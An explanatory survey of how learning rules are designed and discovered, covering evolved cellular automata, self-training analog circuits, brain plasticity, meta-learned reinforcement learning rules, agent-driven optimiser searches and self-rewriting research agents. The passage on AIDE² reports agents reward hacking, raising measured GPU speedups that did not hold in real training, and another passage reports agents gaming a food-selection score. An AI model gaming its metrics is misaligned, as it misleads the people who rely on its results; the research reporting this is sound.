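Their clearest results come from a row of cells that can each take four values. To enter a number x, they put a marker x places from a fixed starting point. The cells then follow one rule until at least half of the active cells have a particular value, and the marker's final position gives the answer. Training uses a genetic algorithm to adjust the rule and a short starting pattern, which together have 70 two-bit parameters. The algorithm repeatedly copies the best of 40,000 candidates with random changes and mixes parts of them. The training inputs ran from 0 to 30 and the test inputs from 30 to 1,000.

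| Task | Generations of search | Correct in training | Correct in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + 1 | 20 | 100% | 100% |
| 2x | 90 | 100% | 100% |
| Remainder of x divided by 4 | 150 | 100% | 100% |
| x/3, rounded | 400 | 100% | 100% |
| 2x if x is odd, x if it is even | 500 | 100% | 100% |
| Product of two numbers | 800 | Under 20% | Under 10% |

The multiplication system had a longer starting pattern, with 110 parameters in total, and its tests used pairs of numbers. The remainder task is hard for an ordinary network with ReLU activations, because the network's output eventually follows a straight line outside the training range. The cellular system handles the task by moving the marker left four places at a time, for example from 15 to 11, 7 and 3, and then stopping. A diagram of its cells shows these steps. The other successful systems also used regular patterns, although the training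 score depended only on the final answer.

Representing numbers as positions probably helped, because adding 1 then means moving a marker one place. Because every cell follows the same rule, a mechanism that works at position 10 can also work at position 1,000. Bocchese and colleagues acknowledge that the readable patterns may partly result from their choice of tasks and representation. They can't say whether multiplication failed because of the search, the representation or the cells themselves.

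They also used Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a grid, and trained only its starting pattern. Training found patterns that added or subtracted small constants, but the researchers tried a million patterns without finding one that added 1 to even numbers and subtracted 1 from odd ones. Random guessing found solutions almost as efficiently as the genetic algorithm, because a small change to the starting pattern usually led to completely different behaviour. Wolfram credits irreducibility with helping a search escape from dead ends, but here unpredictability kept the search from building on earlier patterns.

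On control tasks, the systems did reasonably well but did not beat conventional ones. In one task, a row of 19 cells with three trained coefficients kept a pole balanced on a moving cart for an average of 735 steps out of a maximum of 800, compared with 20 to 25 for random actions. But simple linear controllers can also solve this task. In a harder task, an agent collected items that switched between food and poison without changing their appearance, so it had to taste one to find out which they were. On a scale where 0 means not adapting at all and 1 means eating only food, a grid of 64 cells scored 0.71 and a small conventional recurrent network scored 0.82. These scores come from single training runs.

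Bocchese and colleagues also proved that some systems of this kind can compute anything a computer can, given the right starting pattern. A search through all patterns would therefore eventually find the right one, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it would finish in a practical amount of time.

### An agent that trains on its own labels

All these searches relied on a score that the researchers supplied. In *Spontaneous and Collective Learning in a Minimal Agent-Environment Model* (2026), Ariosto, Garnier-Brun and colleagues studied a learner that gets no score and no correct answers. Its data are points in two overlapping clouds, centred 1 unit from the origin in opposite directions. The learner is a linear classifier, which labels each point by which side of a flat boundary it falls on.

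1. The classifier starts with random weights.
2. It receives a new batch of points and labels them using its current weights.
3. It trains new weights to reproduce those labels, with a penalty on large weights.
4. It repeats this with another batch.

One might expect the classifier to go on repeating its own arbitrary choices. But random weights nearly always line up very slightly with the direction between the clouds, and training can amplify this. If the penalty is very strong, each round multiplies a small alignment by

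r = (1 + 1/σ²) / √(1 + π/(2α)),

where σ is the spread of each cloud and α is the number of points in a batch divided by the number of dimensions. With α = 1 and a spread of 1, r is 1.25, so the alignment grows until the boundary separates the clouds fairly well. With a spread of 1.5, r is 0.90 and the alignment dies away. The dividing line is a spread of about 1.29. Ariosto and colleagues also calculated the dividing line for weaker penalties, and simulations in 1,000 dimensions closely matched it. For this small system, then, theory predicts before training whether learning will start.

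A group of classifiers can sometimes learn when a single one can't. If each classifier trains on a mixture of labels from T others, the 1 under the square root becomes 1/T. With a spread of 1.5 and labels from four others, r rises from 0.90 to 1.07, and learning starts. But when the clouds are far apart, sharing labels can prevent learning unless the penalty is stronger.

The update rule contains no information about the clouds, so the structure has to come from the data, which in this case have only one useful direction to find. With more clouds, the labels matched the true groups less well on average, and the classifier often ended up with fewer labels than groups. The method also performed well on handwritten digits, but the formula doesn't cover them.

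### Circuits that adjust themselves

Physicists have built electrical circuits that learn without a processor. *Demonstration of Decentralized, Physics-Driven Learning* (Dillavou and Stern, 2021) described a network of resistors that trained itself but could learn only linear functions. *Machine Learning Without a Processor* (Dillavou, Beyer and colleagues, 2023) described a network that overcame this limit by using transistors, whose resistance depends on the voltages around them.

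The circuit has 32 adjustable elements. The inputs are voltages applied at certain points, and the output is the voltage at another point. Each element has a gate voltage, G, which controls how well the element conducts and serves as its weight.

The circuit exists in two copies that share the same gate voltages. The free copy receives only the inputs. The clamped copy receives the inputs and also has its output held at the right answer, or moved part of the way towards it. Each element compares the voltage across it in the free copy, V_F, with the voltage across it in the clamped copy, V_C, and its gate voltage changes at the rate

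dG/dt = (V_F² − V_C²) / c.

The constant c depends on the components and is about 0.00073 volt-seconds. Suppose that two elements in a row connect an input of 0.43 volts to the ground, which is at 0 volts, and that the output is the voltage between them. If they conduct equally well, the output is 0.215 volts. If the right answer is 0.31 volts, one training step of a ten-thousandth of a second has these effects:

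| Element | Free voltage | Clamped voltage | Change in G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to output | 0.215 | 0.12 | +0.0044 |
| Output to ground | 0.215 | 0.31 | −0.0069 |

The first element now conducts slightly better and the second slightly worse, so the output rises. If each conductance starts at 1 and changes by 1 for every volt of G, the new output is about 0.2162 volts. Further steps bring it towards 0.31, where the two copies match and the conductances stop changing.

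The whole circuit improves even though each element responds only to its own two voltages, because currents in a network of resistors settle into the pattern that wastes the least power. Forcing the output to a different value therefore wastes extra power. In the example, the extra power is 2 × (0.31 − 0.215)², or twice the squared error, so reducing it also reduces the error. The slope of the extra power with respect to an element's conductance is V_C² − V_F², and the update rule changes the conductance in the opposite direction. *Physical Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applies the rule to simulated circuits that learn from rewards, notes that the extra power and the mean squared error have the same minima. The rule closely approximates gradient descent when the output is clamped only slightly closer to the right answer.

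The circuit learned XOR, which depends on whether two inputs differ, in about five seconds. On 29 other tasks it corrected the average of its output first, then the slope and then the curvature, much as neural networks tend to learn simple functions first. *Analog Physical Systems Can Exhibit Double Descent* (2025) reports double descent, another pattern seen in neural networks, in a circuit with 32 elements. These patterns evidently don't depend on a digital computer or on backpropagation.

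Once trained, the circuit produces an answer in microseconds and uses very little energy. However, its learning circuitry uses a lot of power, and the capacitors that store the gate voltages don't hold them reliably for long. Dillavou and colleagues also found that small imperfections in the elements limited the circuit's accuracy. In long runs, these imperfections pushed many gate voltages to extreme values, which made the trained circuit hard to interpret.

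### Larger circuits in simulation

No transistor circuit of this kind built in hardware has had more than 32 elements, but *Contrastive local learning in large nonlinear analog circuits* (Pandey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulated much larger ones. A circuit with 1,247 transistors correctly classified 353 of 360 small images of handwritten digits (98%), compared with about 96% for linear classifiers. Another with 13,664 transistors learned to predict the next word in sentences about quantum mechanics, using a vocabulary of 122 tokens. At its training settings, 95% of the sentences it generated were grammatical, and 73% did not appear in the training data.

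These simulations are a limited test of whether local adjustments can train a deep network. The digit and language circuits connect inputs directly to outputs, with no middle layer. A third circuit, which classifies radar signals, has five middle nodes, but the gate voltages between the inputs and those nodes changed by only about 0.005 volts on average, while the gate voltages next to the outputs changed by 0.2 to 0.9 volts. Most of the learning took place near the outputs, where it is easiest to tell which way to adjust a voltage.

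Researchers are still working out when local rules are reliable, even in simple circuits. *Physical Neural Networks Need Nonlinearity, Amplification, and Suppression for Learning* (2026) points out that such a rule can push a circuit in the wrong direction if the signs of the voltages don't meet a certain condition. *Coercivity and Local Convergence of Physical Learning in Linear Circuits* (2026) considers when simpler circuits, without transistors, are guaranteed to learn.

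### Learning rules in brains

Synapses, the connections between nerve cells, also seem to change in response to mostly local signals. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a connection strengthens when one cell repeatedly helps to make another fire. A common mathematical version increases the connection's strength in proportion to the product of the two cells' activities. Later experiments showed that many synapses strengthen if the sending cell fires shortly before the receiving cell, and weaken if the order is reversed.

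Neither rule depends on whether the result was useful. Dopamine may supply this information. In experiments with monkeys, dopamine cells fired more when juice arrived unexpectedly and less when expected juice didn't arrive. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed that these cells signal a prediction error, which is the reward received minus the reward expected. Reinforcement learning algorithms use the same quantity. If an animal expects a reward of 0.8 and gets 1, the error is 0.2, and a learning rate of 0.5 raises its expectation by half the error, to 0.9.

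Biologists don't yet know the brain's full update rule. *Synaptic Plasticity Is Predicted by Spatiotemporal Firing Rate Patterns* notes that evidence for lasting changes comes mainly from slices of brain tissue that researchers stimulated in precise, repeated patterns. It is unclear whether the same rules apply in living animals, where activity is much more variable. *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens* describes a different rule in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, where a single electrical event in a cell's branches can strengthen inputs that were active seconds before or after it.

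A general reward signal also doesn't identify which of many connections caused an error. Backpropagation solves this problem in artificial networks, but it would be hard for a brain to carry out. According to *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, one difficulty is that backpropagation has to store a network's activity between separate phases for answering and learning. The paper proposes a circuit of cortical cells that could avoid this by learning all the time.

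### Prospective configuration

Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) propose in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* that the brain learns by a method called prospective configuration. The network's activity first settles into a pattern that better fits the correct outcome, and the weights then change to make that pattern more likely. In backpropagation, the weights change first, which alters the activity the next time the network runs.

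In their example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. It should stop expecting the sound but still expect the smell. Suppose a single middle cell connects the sight to both expectations, and the input and all three weights are 1. Both predictions are then 1, but the correct values are 0 for the sound and 1 for the smell.

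Given the error in the sound, backpropagation with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the weight from the sight to the middle cell and the weight from the middle cell to the sound. Lowering the weight from the sight also weakens the prediction of the smell.

Prospective configuration works as follows.

1. Hold the sight, the sound and the smell at their observed values.
2. Let the middle cell's activity, h, settle where the sum of the squared errors is lowest. The errors are h − 1 for the middle cell, 0 − h for the sound and 1 − h for the smell, so h settles at ⅔.
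3. Change each weight by the learning rate times the error at its far end times the activity at its near end. The smell now has a positive error of ⅓, so its weight increases.

| | Backpropagation | Prospective configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Weight from sight to middle cell | 0.9 | 0.967 |
| Weight from middle cell to sound | 0.9 | 0.956 |
| Weight from middle cell to smell | 1 | 1.022 |
| New prediction of sound (correct value 0) | 0.81 | 0.92 |
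| New prediction of smell (correct value 1) | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Backpropagation corrects the sound prediction faster in this step, but it also lowers the smell prediction by more than half that amount. Prospective configuration lowers the smell prediction by less than a sixth as much as it lowers the sound prediction.

Song and colleagues implemented the method in predictive coding networks, a family of brain models in which separate cells represent prediction errors. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method, and in a 15-layer network that classified images, test error still fell faster than with backpropagation. The advantage grew with depth. They also report better results when a network learns from one example at a time or learns several tasks in turn, as animals often must.

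They argue that the method explains the results of several learning experiments on humans and rats that backpropagation doesn't explain. This evidence is indirect because it comes from comparing simulations with behaviour and neural activity, so it doesn't show that synapses follow the rule. The machine learning tests were variants of standard benchmark problems, far smaller than the training of a language model. Letting the activity settle before each update also takes extra computation on an ordinary computer.

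### What a simple rule leaves out

An update rule can fit on one line and still determine only part of what a system learns. Pandey and colleagues trained the same digit circuit with the same rule and data, using 49 combinations of learning rate and clamping strength. Accuracy ranged from near chance to 98%. They had to run experiments to find out which combinations worked, much as engineers do with neural networks. Their language circuit also relied on earlier training by conventional methods, because the numbers that represented each word came from SciBERT, a language model already trained that way on scientific text.

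The selection criterion can matter just as much. For the task with food and poison, Bocchese and colleagues wanted agents to be selective, so they used a score that gave diminishing returns for eating more food. Some agents scored well without searching for long. The recurrent network stopped moving for good after eating poison, and the grid of cells often turned on the spot. The researchers had already added a penalty for turning, which reduced the problem but did not remove it. The search procedure worked as intended, and the behaviour came largely from the formula for the score and the way new items appeared.

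The effects of scale are harder to study in small systems. Dillavou and colleagues compare the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, with humans, who have about 100 billion. In most materials, a very large number of particles behaves much like a merely large number, so physicists can learn a lot from small simulations. But in brains, every added neuron brings more connections that can learn. A circuit with 32 transistors can show that a local rule works, but not what a circuit with billions of transistors would learn using the same rule.

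## Experiments in which machines search for learning algorithms

People wrote the update rules of all the trained systems described so far. But an update rule is a program, so a computer can search for one. It generates candidate rules, trains small systems with each and keeps the rules that give the best results. This requires a way to score the results and enough computing power to train many systems, but no theory of why one rule works better than another.

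### Evolving programs

Esteban Real and colleagues tried this with complete learning programs in 2020. Their system, AutoML-Zero, built programs out of basic mathematical operations, changed them at random and kept those that learned best, in imitation of evolution. In 2023 Xiangning Chen and colleagues used a search over programs to find Lion, an optimiser. (Engineers use this word for an update rule that turns the slopes of the loss into changes to the weights.)

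Lion keeps a running average of recent slopes and uses only its sign. If the averages for two weights are 0.5 and −0.02, both weights move by the same distance, in opposite directions. Lion needs half as much memory as AdamW, a standard optimiser for language models, which stores two numbers per weight. But it isn't always better. When Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *OPTScientist*, trained a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, the loss was lower with AdamW (0.898 bits per byte of text) than with Lion (0.920). Nobody can yet work out from the two formulas which optimiser will do better on a given model.

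### A learning rule that is itself a network

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards instead of correct answers. Most algorithms for this rely on a quantity that people chose, the value of a situation, which is the total reward the agent can expect from then on. DQN, an algorithm from Google DeepMind, learns to predict this value for each possible action. If an action earns a reward of 1 and leads to a situation with a predicted value of 5, DQN moves its prediction for that action towards 6, or slightly less because it discounts later rewards.

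*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) used a search to find both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from the predictions. The search used only toy environments, but it found an alternative to values, and agents trained with the resulting rule could also learn Atari video games to some extent. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger search, called DiscoRL, in which the update rule is a neural network called the meta-network.

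1. Many agents start learning, each in its own game. An agent's network outputs a probability for each action, along with extra predictions that have no fixed meaning.
2. The meta-network reads the agent's actions, rewards and outputs, and produces a target for each output.
3. Gradient descent moves the agent's outputs towards these targets.
4. After some learning, the program estimates how well the agents are doing and calculates how a small change to each weight of the meta-network would have affected this.
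5. It adjusts the meta-network in the direction that improves the agents' performance, and the process repeats.

The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first the agents learn nothing useful. After the search, its weights stay fixed and it can train new agents in other environments.

Step 4 requires a slope taken through the agents' own learning, which the one-weight machine from the first section illustrates. Its weight starts at 0 and should be 2, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η moves the weight to 2η. The loss is then 2(1 − η)², and its slope with respect to η is −4(1 − η). If η starts at 0.1, this slope is −3.6, and a step of gradient descent on η itself, with a step size of 0.1, raises η to 0.46. Further steps raise it to 0.68 and 0.81, and it approaches 1, the best learning rate, as algebra had already shown. DiscoRL does the same with all the weights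 of the meta-network in place of η, for problems where nobody can find the best values by algebra.

### How well the discovered rule works

The first rule, Disco57, came from a search on 57 Atari games. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), it reached an interquartile mean of 13.86 on Atari, higher than any earlier rule designed by people. The interquartile mean is the average after dropping the top and bottom quarters of the scores. Researchers usually scale Atari scores so that 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. The agents in this test started from scratch, but the search had used the same games to shape the rule.

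Tests in other environments are therefore better evidence that a rule is general. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues tried Disco57 on two collections of games that the search had not used, ProcGen and DMLab-30. A second search, which included these collections, produced Disco103. They then tested both rules on three further games: Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that DiscoRL beat or was competitive with the best existing methods on several benchmarks. It also worked for agents much larger than those in the search, and the rule improved when the search used more games and more varied ones.

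*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) reports that the search for Disco103 used 2,048 of Google's specialised processor cores for 60 hours. Gaspard wanted a source of training games that needed less computation, and used random neural networks to determine how each game responded to actions and what it rewarded. A search on 16 such games took about 616 GPU hours. The table compares the resulting rule with Disco103 and DQN on six games designed by people. Each score is an average over five agents, and higher is better.

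| Game | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 189 | 441 | 389 |

GREMLIN's rule did better than its random starting version on all 26 games that Gaspard tested, so training on random games can improve a rule. It didn't beat DQN on any of the six human-designed games, perhaps because the training games were too alike or the search was too short. Disco103 did worse than DQN on four of the six. The agents in these tests were small networks that took the game's memory as input instead of the screen, and they trained for much less time than the agents in the DiscoRL study. The results suggest that a discovered rule may lose its advantage under different conditions, but they don't contradict that study.

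### What the rule has learned to do

When Oh, Kemaev and colleagues analysed the extra predictions that the search had invented, they found that these carried information about the fairly near future, such as large rewards and how undecided the agent would be about its next actions. A value adds up all expected rewards, so it doesn't give this information separately. The analysis describes what the predictions correlate with, but it doesn't give a short formula for the rule.

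Disco103 also has a memory, a set of numbers that the meta-network updates as an agent learns. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) calls the rule's machinery an "uninspected black box" and tests what the memory does. In one experiment, Luo multiplied all the rewards in a simple game called Catch by a constant. With the memory working, agents played well at every multiplier tested from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo reset the memory to zero after each update, agents played well only at multipliers from 1 to 1,000. The memory evidently helps the rule work when rewards are small.

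In another experiment, Luo reversed the effects of the agent's actions partway through training. Disco103, the discovered rule, seemed to recover much better than DQN, but the two methods were storing different amounts of past experience. When both stored the same amount, DQN recovered slightly better, so Disco103's apparent advantage came from the amount of old data rather than the rule itself.

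Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, tested Disco103 in teams, although the search that found it had used only single agents. In a cooking game, agents trained by a standard method called MAPPO scored 18.5 with their usual partners but only 3.0 with unfamiliar ones, while agents trained by Disco103 scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners. In short runs of a navigation task, Disco103 raised the team's score while the agent's own contribution got worse. With eight times as much training, Disco103 overtook MAPPO. Luo and Li needed more than 1,800 runs to establish results like these. Even after the search had found the rule, researchers had to study it through experiments, much as they study trained networks.

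*Discovered Policy Optimisation* shows that people can sometimes turn a discovered rule into a formula. It started from Mirror Learning, a theoretical framework that covers many reinforcement learning algorithms, and searched for only one function within it. By analysing the function it found, the researchers were able to write down a new algorithm that performed as well as the best existing ones on simulated control tasks. The framework probably made the function easier to interpret, because it had already fixed its role.

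### Agents that edit training programs

Random changes seldom improve a long program, so more recent searches use language models, which are trained on much of the research literature and can write plausible changes. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) let language-model agents edit three publicly available training programs. In each trial, an agent stated a hypothesis, changed the code and submitted the changed code to a scoring program that the agent could not alter. Later agents could read the results, including crashes, and people did not intervene once the search had begun.

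| Goal | Trials | Start | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss for a 16-megabyte language model trained for ten minutes | 900 | 1.0810 | 1.0722 (0.81% lower) |
| Highest test score for a small language model, NanoChat, in limited time | 200 | 0.1618 | 0.2244 (38.7% higher) |
| Shortest time to train an image classifier to 96% accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 97 | 26.36 seconds | 25.15 seconds (4.59% shorter) |

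The largest gain came mainly from faster computation. An agent replaced the slow version of attention that NanoChat was using, and later agents used the time saved to train on more text. One such trial accounted for more than half of the improvement. On CIFAR-10, part of the saving came from skipping accuracy checks that were needed only for the program's logs. Changes like these are useful to engineers but add little to the understanding of learning. Ning and colleagues accept that their agents combined known techniques and proposed nothing as new as the transformer was when it was introduced.

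On the first task, agents that could read the record of earlier trials found 16 improvements in 200 trials, while agents that saw only the current best score found three. The agents were thus learning from experiments, as human engineers do, instead of calculating the answer in advance.

### New optimisers

Two other studies tried to improve Muon, a human-designed optimiser introduced in 2024. Muon treats the update to each weight matrix as a whole and gives it equal strength in every direction. If the averaged slopes would change the matrix by 10 units in one direction and 0.1 in another, Muon changes it by the same amount in both.

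Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Researcher*, gave an agent this task and a language model of 124 million parameters. The agent worked for over 20 hours without human intervention and ran more than 40 experiments, changing one thing at a time. Its best version lowered perplexity by about 5% compared with Muon. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the loss fell by about 0.05.

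About two-fifths of this gain came from weight decay, a standard technique that the supplied version of Muon lacked. The rest came from normalising the averaged slopes before Muon's main step. Muon carries out that step by repeated approximation, and the agent found that normalised input gives a more accurate result in the same number of repetitions. Three groups of human researchers had already published related ideas, and Zimmer and colleagues can't say whether any of the agent's version is new. They tested it on one architecture and one dataset.

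Li and colleagues used a more restricted search. Their agents could combine only certain building blocks, many of them taken from existing optimisers, and a compiler rejected invalid combinations before any training. The result, RS-MR, also normalises before Muon's main step. It weakens the update for blocks of weights where the current slopes disagree with the running average. On the model with 1.1 billion parameters, RS-MR reached a loss of 0.7984, 0.57% lower than Muon's 0.8029. Its loss was lower at every check during training, and it needed only 0.4% more memory for its stored values.

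The two searches and the human researchers all arrived at some form of normalisation, which suggests that it is useful beyond a single test. However, Li and colleagues leave a theoretical explanation of why RS-MR improves on Muon to future work. They also warn that results may differ for larger models and other kinds of data.

### Searching at small scale and testing at larger scale

*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether the results of a search hold up in larger models. It searched for variants of attention that need less computation on long texts, starting from a human design called DeltaNet. Over 1,773 rounds, agents proposed architectures and tested them in models with about 20 million parameters. They then tried the promising ones at 340 million parameters, where 105 did better than DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues trained five of these at 1.3 billion parameters,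 each on 100 billion tokens. The table shows average accuracy for DeltaNet and three of the five.

| Architecture | Benchmarks used in the search | Held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.76% | 44.74% |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | 57.28% | 44.99% |
| HierGateNet | 56.59% | 45.40% |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet | 55.74% | 44.93% |

FusionGatedFIRNet had the highest score on the benchmarks used in the search, 1.52 points above DeltaNet, but its lead on the held-out benchmarks was only 0.25 points. AdaMultiPathGateNet no longer had a lead on the search benchmarks. The gains didn't disappear at larger scale, but the small-scale results were poor predictors of how large the gains would be.

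Xu and colleagues also traced where the agents' ideas came from. Before the search, they had given the agents about 150 notes drawn from 100 research papers. They classified 10.1% of all the proposed architectures as novel and the rest as derived from the notes or from earlier trials. Of the 105 successful architectures, they classified only 6.6% as novel.

The same system searched for a better way to train language models on mathematics problems. The usual algorithm, GRPO, has the model write several answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Ten of the new algorithms beat GRPO on a model with 4 billion parameters. On a model with 14 billion, three of them were still clearly better across all the subjects tested. The best algorithm raised accuracy on a set of competition problems from 20% to about 32%.

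Some of the changes in these algorithms are smaller than they sound. One algorithm compares each answer's reward with that of every other answer in the group, applies the tanh function to each difference, and averages the results. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and one answer in four is right. Subtracting the average reward gives 0.75 for the right answer and −0.25 for the others, while the new method gives 0.76 and −0.25. When rewards are only 0 or 1, the two methods always agree apart from a constant factor, so any improvement would have to come from how the algorithm scales and limits its updates.

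### Agents that rewrite themselves

An agent that improves training programs can also edit its own code. The original Gödel machine was designed to do this only after proving that the change would help. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, relies on tests instead. It keeps an archive of coding agents, has them rewrite their own code, and measures how well the new versions solve software problems. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that this score is a proxy for the ability to write code that improves the agent. A proof would have covered a rewrite's effect on later rewrites, which a coding test doesn't measure directly.

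Srikanth and colleagues built a similar system, AIDE², for agents that do AI research. An agent consists of a language model and the surrounding code, or harness, which determines what information the model receives, which solution to work on next and which to submit. AIDE² rewrites the harness but does not change the model's weights.

1. An outer agent reads the code and scores of earlier research agents and rewrites the best one.
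2. The new agent works on a fixed set of research tasks, with the same budget as its predecessors.
3. A separate program scores its solutions on data that the new agent can't see.
4. If the average score is higher than the previous best, the new agent becomes the one to rewrite next.

In eight days the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the score from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that the company Weco AI had developed over two years scored 0.749. The final agent matched or beat Weco AI's agent on four benchmarks that were not used in the search, including a weather-forecasting problem unlike any of the original tasks. However, an agent from the middle of the run did better than the final one on two of the four.

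The rewrites also reduced reward hacking, in which an agent raises its measured score without achieving the real purpose. The researchers asked agents to speed up small programs for graphics processors, then checked whether the speed gains also appeared in actual training runs. The rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32%, although the search had not selected for a lower rate.

Most of the accepted changes adapt known methods to practical problems. The final agent uses a formula from 2002, which balances trying new options against repeating successful ones, to divide its effort among five styles of solution. It also shows the language model a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the whole history, which made prompts 7 to 50 times shorter on the held-out benchmarks. Srikanth and colleagues can't tell which components cause the improvement or whether some are useless leftovers. One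 new rule was supposed to stop the agent from choosing solutions that had scored well by luck, but when the researchers replayed the held-out runs, they found that the rule had never changed the agent's choice.

For self-improvement to speed up, each new agent must also be better at producing the next one. Srikanth and colleagues tested this by using an agent from the middle of the run as the outer agent and comparing it with the company's agent. After three runs of 50 steps, the average scores were 0.780 for the discovered agent and 0.782 for the company's. With so few runs, they couldn't tell whether either was better, and more would have been too expensive. The experiment shows that a system can improve itself repeatedly, but not that the improvements accelerate.

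### The cost of relying on tests

A search that compares many candidates will sometimes accept one that scored well only by chance. Suppose 100 rewrites are all as good as the original, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of the 100 will typically score about 0.025 too high, and the search will accept it as an improvement. Reusing a test set causes the same problem on a smaller scale. Srikanth and colleagues reduced it by averaging several runs and reserving separate benchmarks for the end, but they note that one false acceptance can still misdirect the rest of the search.

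Returns can also diminish quickly. In the study by Ning and colleagues, the first 200 of the 900 trials on the 16-megabyte model produced nearly nine-tenths of the total gain. AIDE² accepted five rewrites in its first 50 steps and two in the next 50. Neither search changed its goal or tasks, so the easiest improvements may have run out.

In all these studies, people chose the goals and much of what the search could change. DiscoRL could alter the targets that its agents learned from, but the agents still learned by gradient descent. Li and colleagues chose the building blocks for their optimisers, and Srikanth and colleagues fixed the rule for accepting rewrites. Yang (2026) argues in *Continually Self-Improving AI* that AI can search through more versions of a learning algorithm than researchers could explore by hand. This is an advantage only if each version takes little compute to test.

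The computation needed to test candidates seriously limits searches for large models. At an estimated six operations per parameter per token, training one of Xu and colleagues' largest models took about 6,500 times as much computation as training one of their smallest. A single full-size test therefore took more computation than small tests of all 1,350 architectures that the search generated. Researchers have to select candidates at small scale and hope that the ranking holds at full size. Theory could help without replacing the search, as μP already does by predicting how the best learning rate changes with a network's width. No comparable theory yet predicts which new optimisers or architectures will keep their advantage in larger models.

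## How training methods are found in practice

Engineers adopt a training method when it works in their tests, without waiting for a theory that explains it. An explanation may come later, may change, or may never be found. Batch normalisation, Adam and Muon are three widely used methods whose histories are detailed enough to show whether the result or the explanation came first.

### Batch normalisation

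In 2015 Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google introduced batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training. If one unit outputs 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the four examples in a batch, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 2.24. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The network then multiplies these values by one learned parameter and adds another, so training can still adjust the range of values the next layer receives.

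Ioffe and Szegedy proposed batch normalisation because each layer learns from the outputs of the layers before it, and those outputs keep changing as the earlier layers learn. They called this internal covariate shift, and argued that holding the mean and spread steady would save the later layers from constantly readjusting. On ImageNet, a network with batch normalisation matched the original's accuracy in a fourteenth of the training steps, and the method soon became standard for image networks.

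In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues tested the explanation.

1. They added random noise to the values after each normalising step. The noise had a mean and spread that kept changing, so the inputs to each layer were less stable than in a network without batch normalisation.
2. The noisy network trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalisation, and clearly better than one with none.
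3. They also measured how much the slopes for one layer changed when the earlier layers took their training step. Batch normalisation often failed to reduce this change, and sometimes increased it.

"How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?" (2018) proposed that batch normalisation makes the loss surface smoother. The slope at the current weights then remains a good guide over a longer distance, so training can take larger steps. The paper proved a version of this for a single normalising layer, and found that other ways of rescaling worked about as well, even though they don't hold the mean and spread steady.

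The result was published with an explanation, but only the result held up. A better explanation came three years later, when engineers were already convinced. It still doesn't let anyone predict how much faster a particular network will train.

### Adam

Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced Adam in 2014. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of recent slopes and another of their squares. It divides the first by the square root of the second and multiplies the result by the learning rate. If one weight has a steady slope of 100 and another a steady slope of 0.01, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001 changes them by 0.1 and 0.00001. Adam changes both by about 0.001. If a slope keeps switching sign, its average is close to 0 and the weight hardly moves.

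Kingma and Ba designed Adam to combine the strengths of two earlier optimisers, and offered a proof that it would do well on convex problems, whose loss is shaped like a single bowl. In 2018 Sashank Reddi and colleagues found a mistake in the proof and gave a simple problem on which Adam fails. One weight must stay between −1 and 1, and the slope of the loss repeats the pattern 3, −1, −1. The slopes in each cycle add up to 1, so the total loss is lowest at −1, and gradient descent takes the weight there. But if Adam gives little weight to past slopes, it shrinks the step for the large slope until it is about as long as the other two. The weight then takes one step down and two steps up in every cycle, and ends at 1, the worst possible value.

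Reddi and colleagues also published a corrected version with a valid proof. Most engineers kept using Adam, or its variant AdamW, because problems like this one rarely seemed to arise in real networks.

Adam's advantage over plain gradient descent with small random batches is largest on language models. The plain method can match Adam on many image classifiers but usually does much worse on transformers. Researchers have offered several explanations for this difference.

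- One is noise. A random batch of text occasionally produces a very large slope, and Adam limits the damage. Frederik Kunstner and colleagues tested this in 2023 by using the whole training set for each step, which removes the noise. The gap between the methods remained, and even grew.
- In 2024 they suggested rare words as the cause. A word that makes up one in a thousand tokens contributes only about a thousandth of the average slope, so gradient descent learns it very slowly. Adam's division cancels much of this difference. They reproduced the gap in image classifiers by making some classes of picture rare.
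- Yushun Zhang and colleagues pointed in the same year to curvature, which differs greatly between the parts of a transformer, so that no single learning rate suits them all.
- In 2025 Teodora Srećković and colleagues found that a well-tuned form of gradient descent could come close to Adam on language models if the batches were small.

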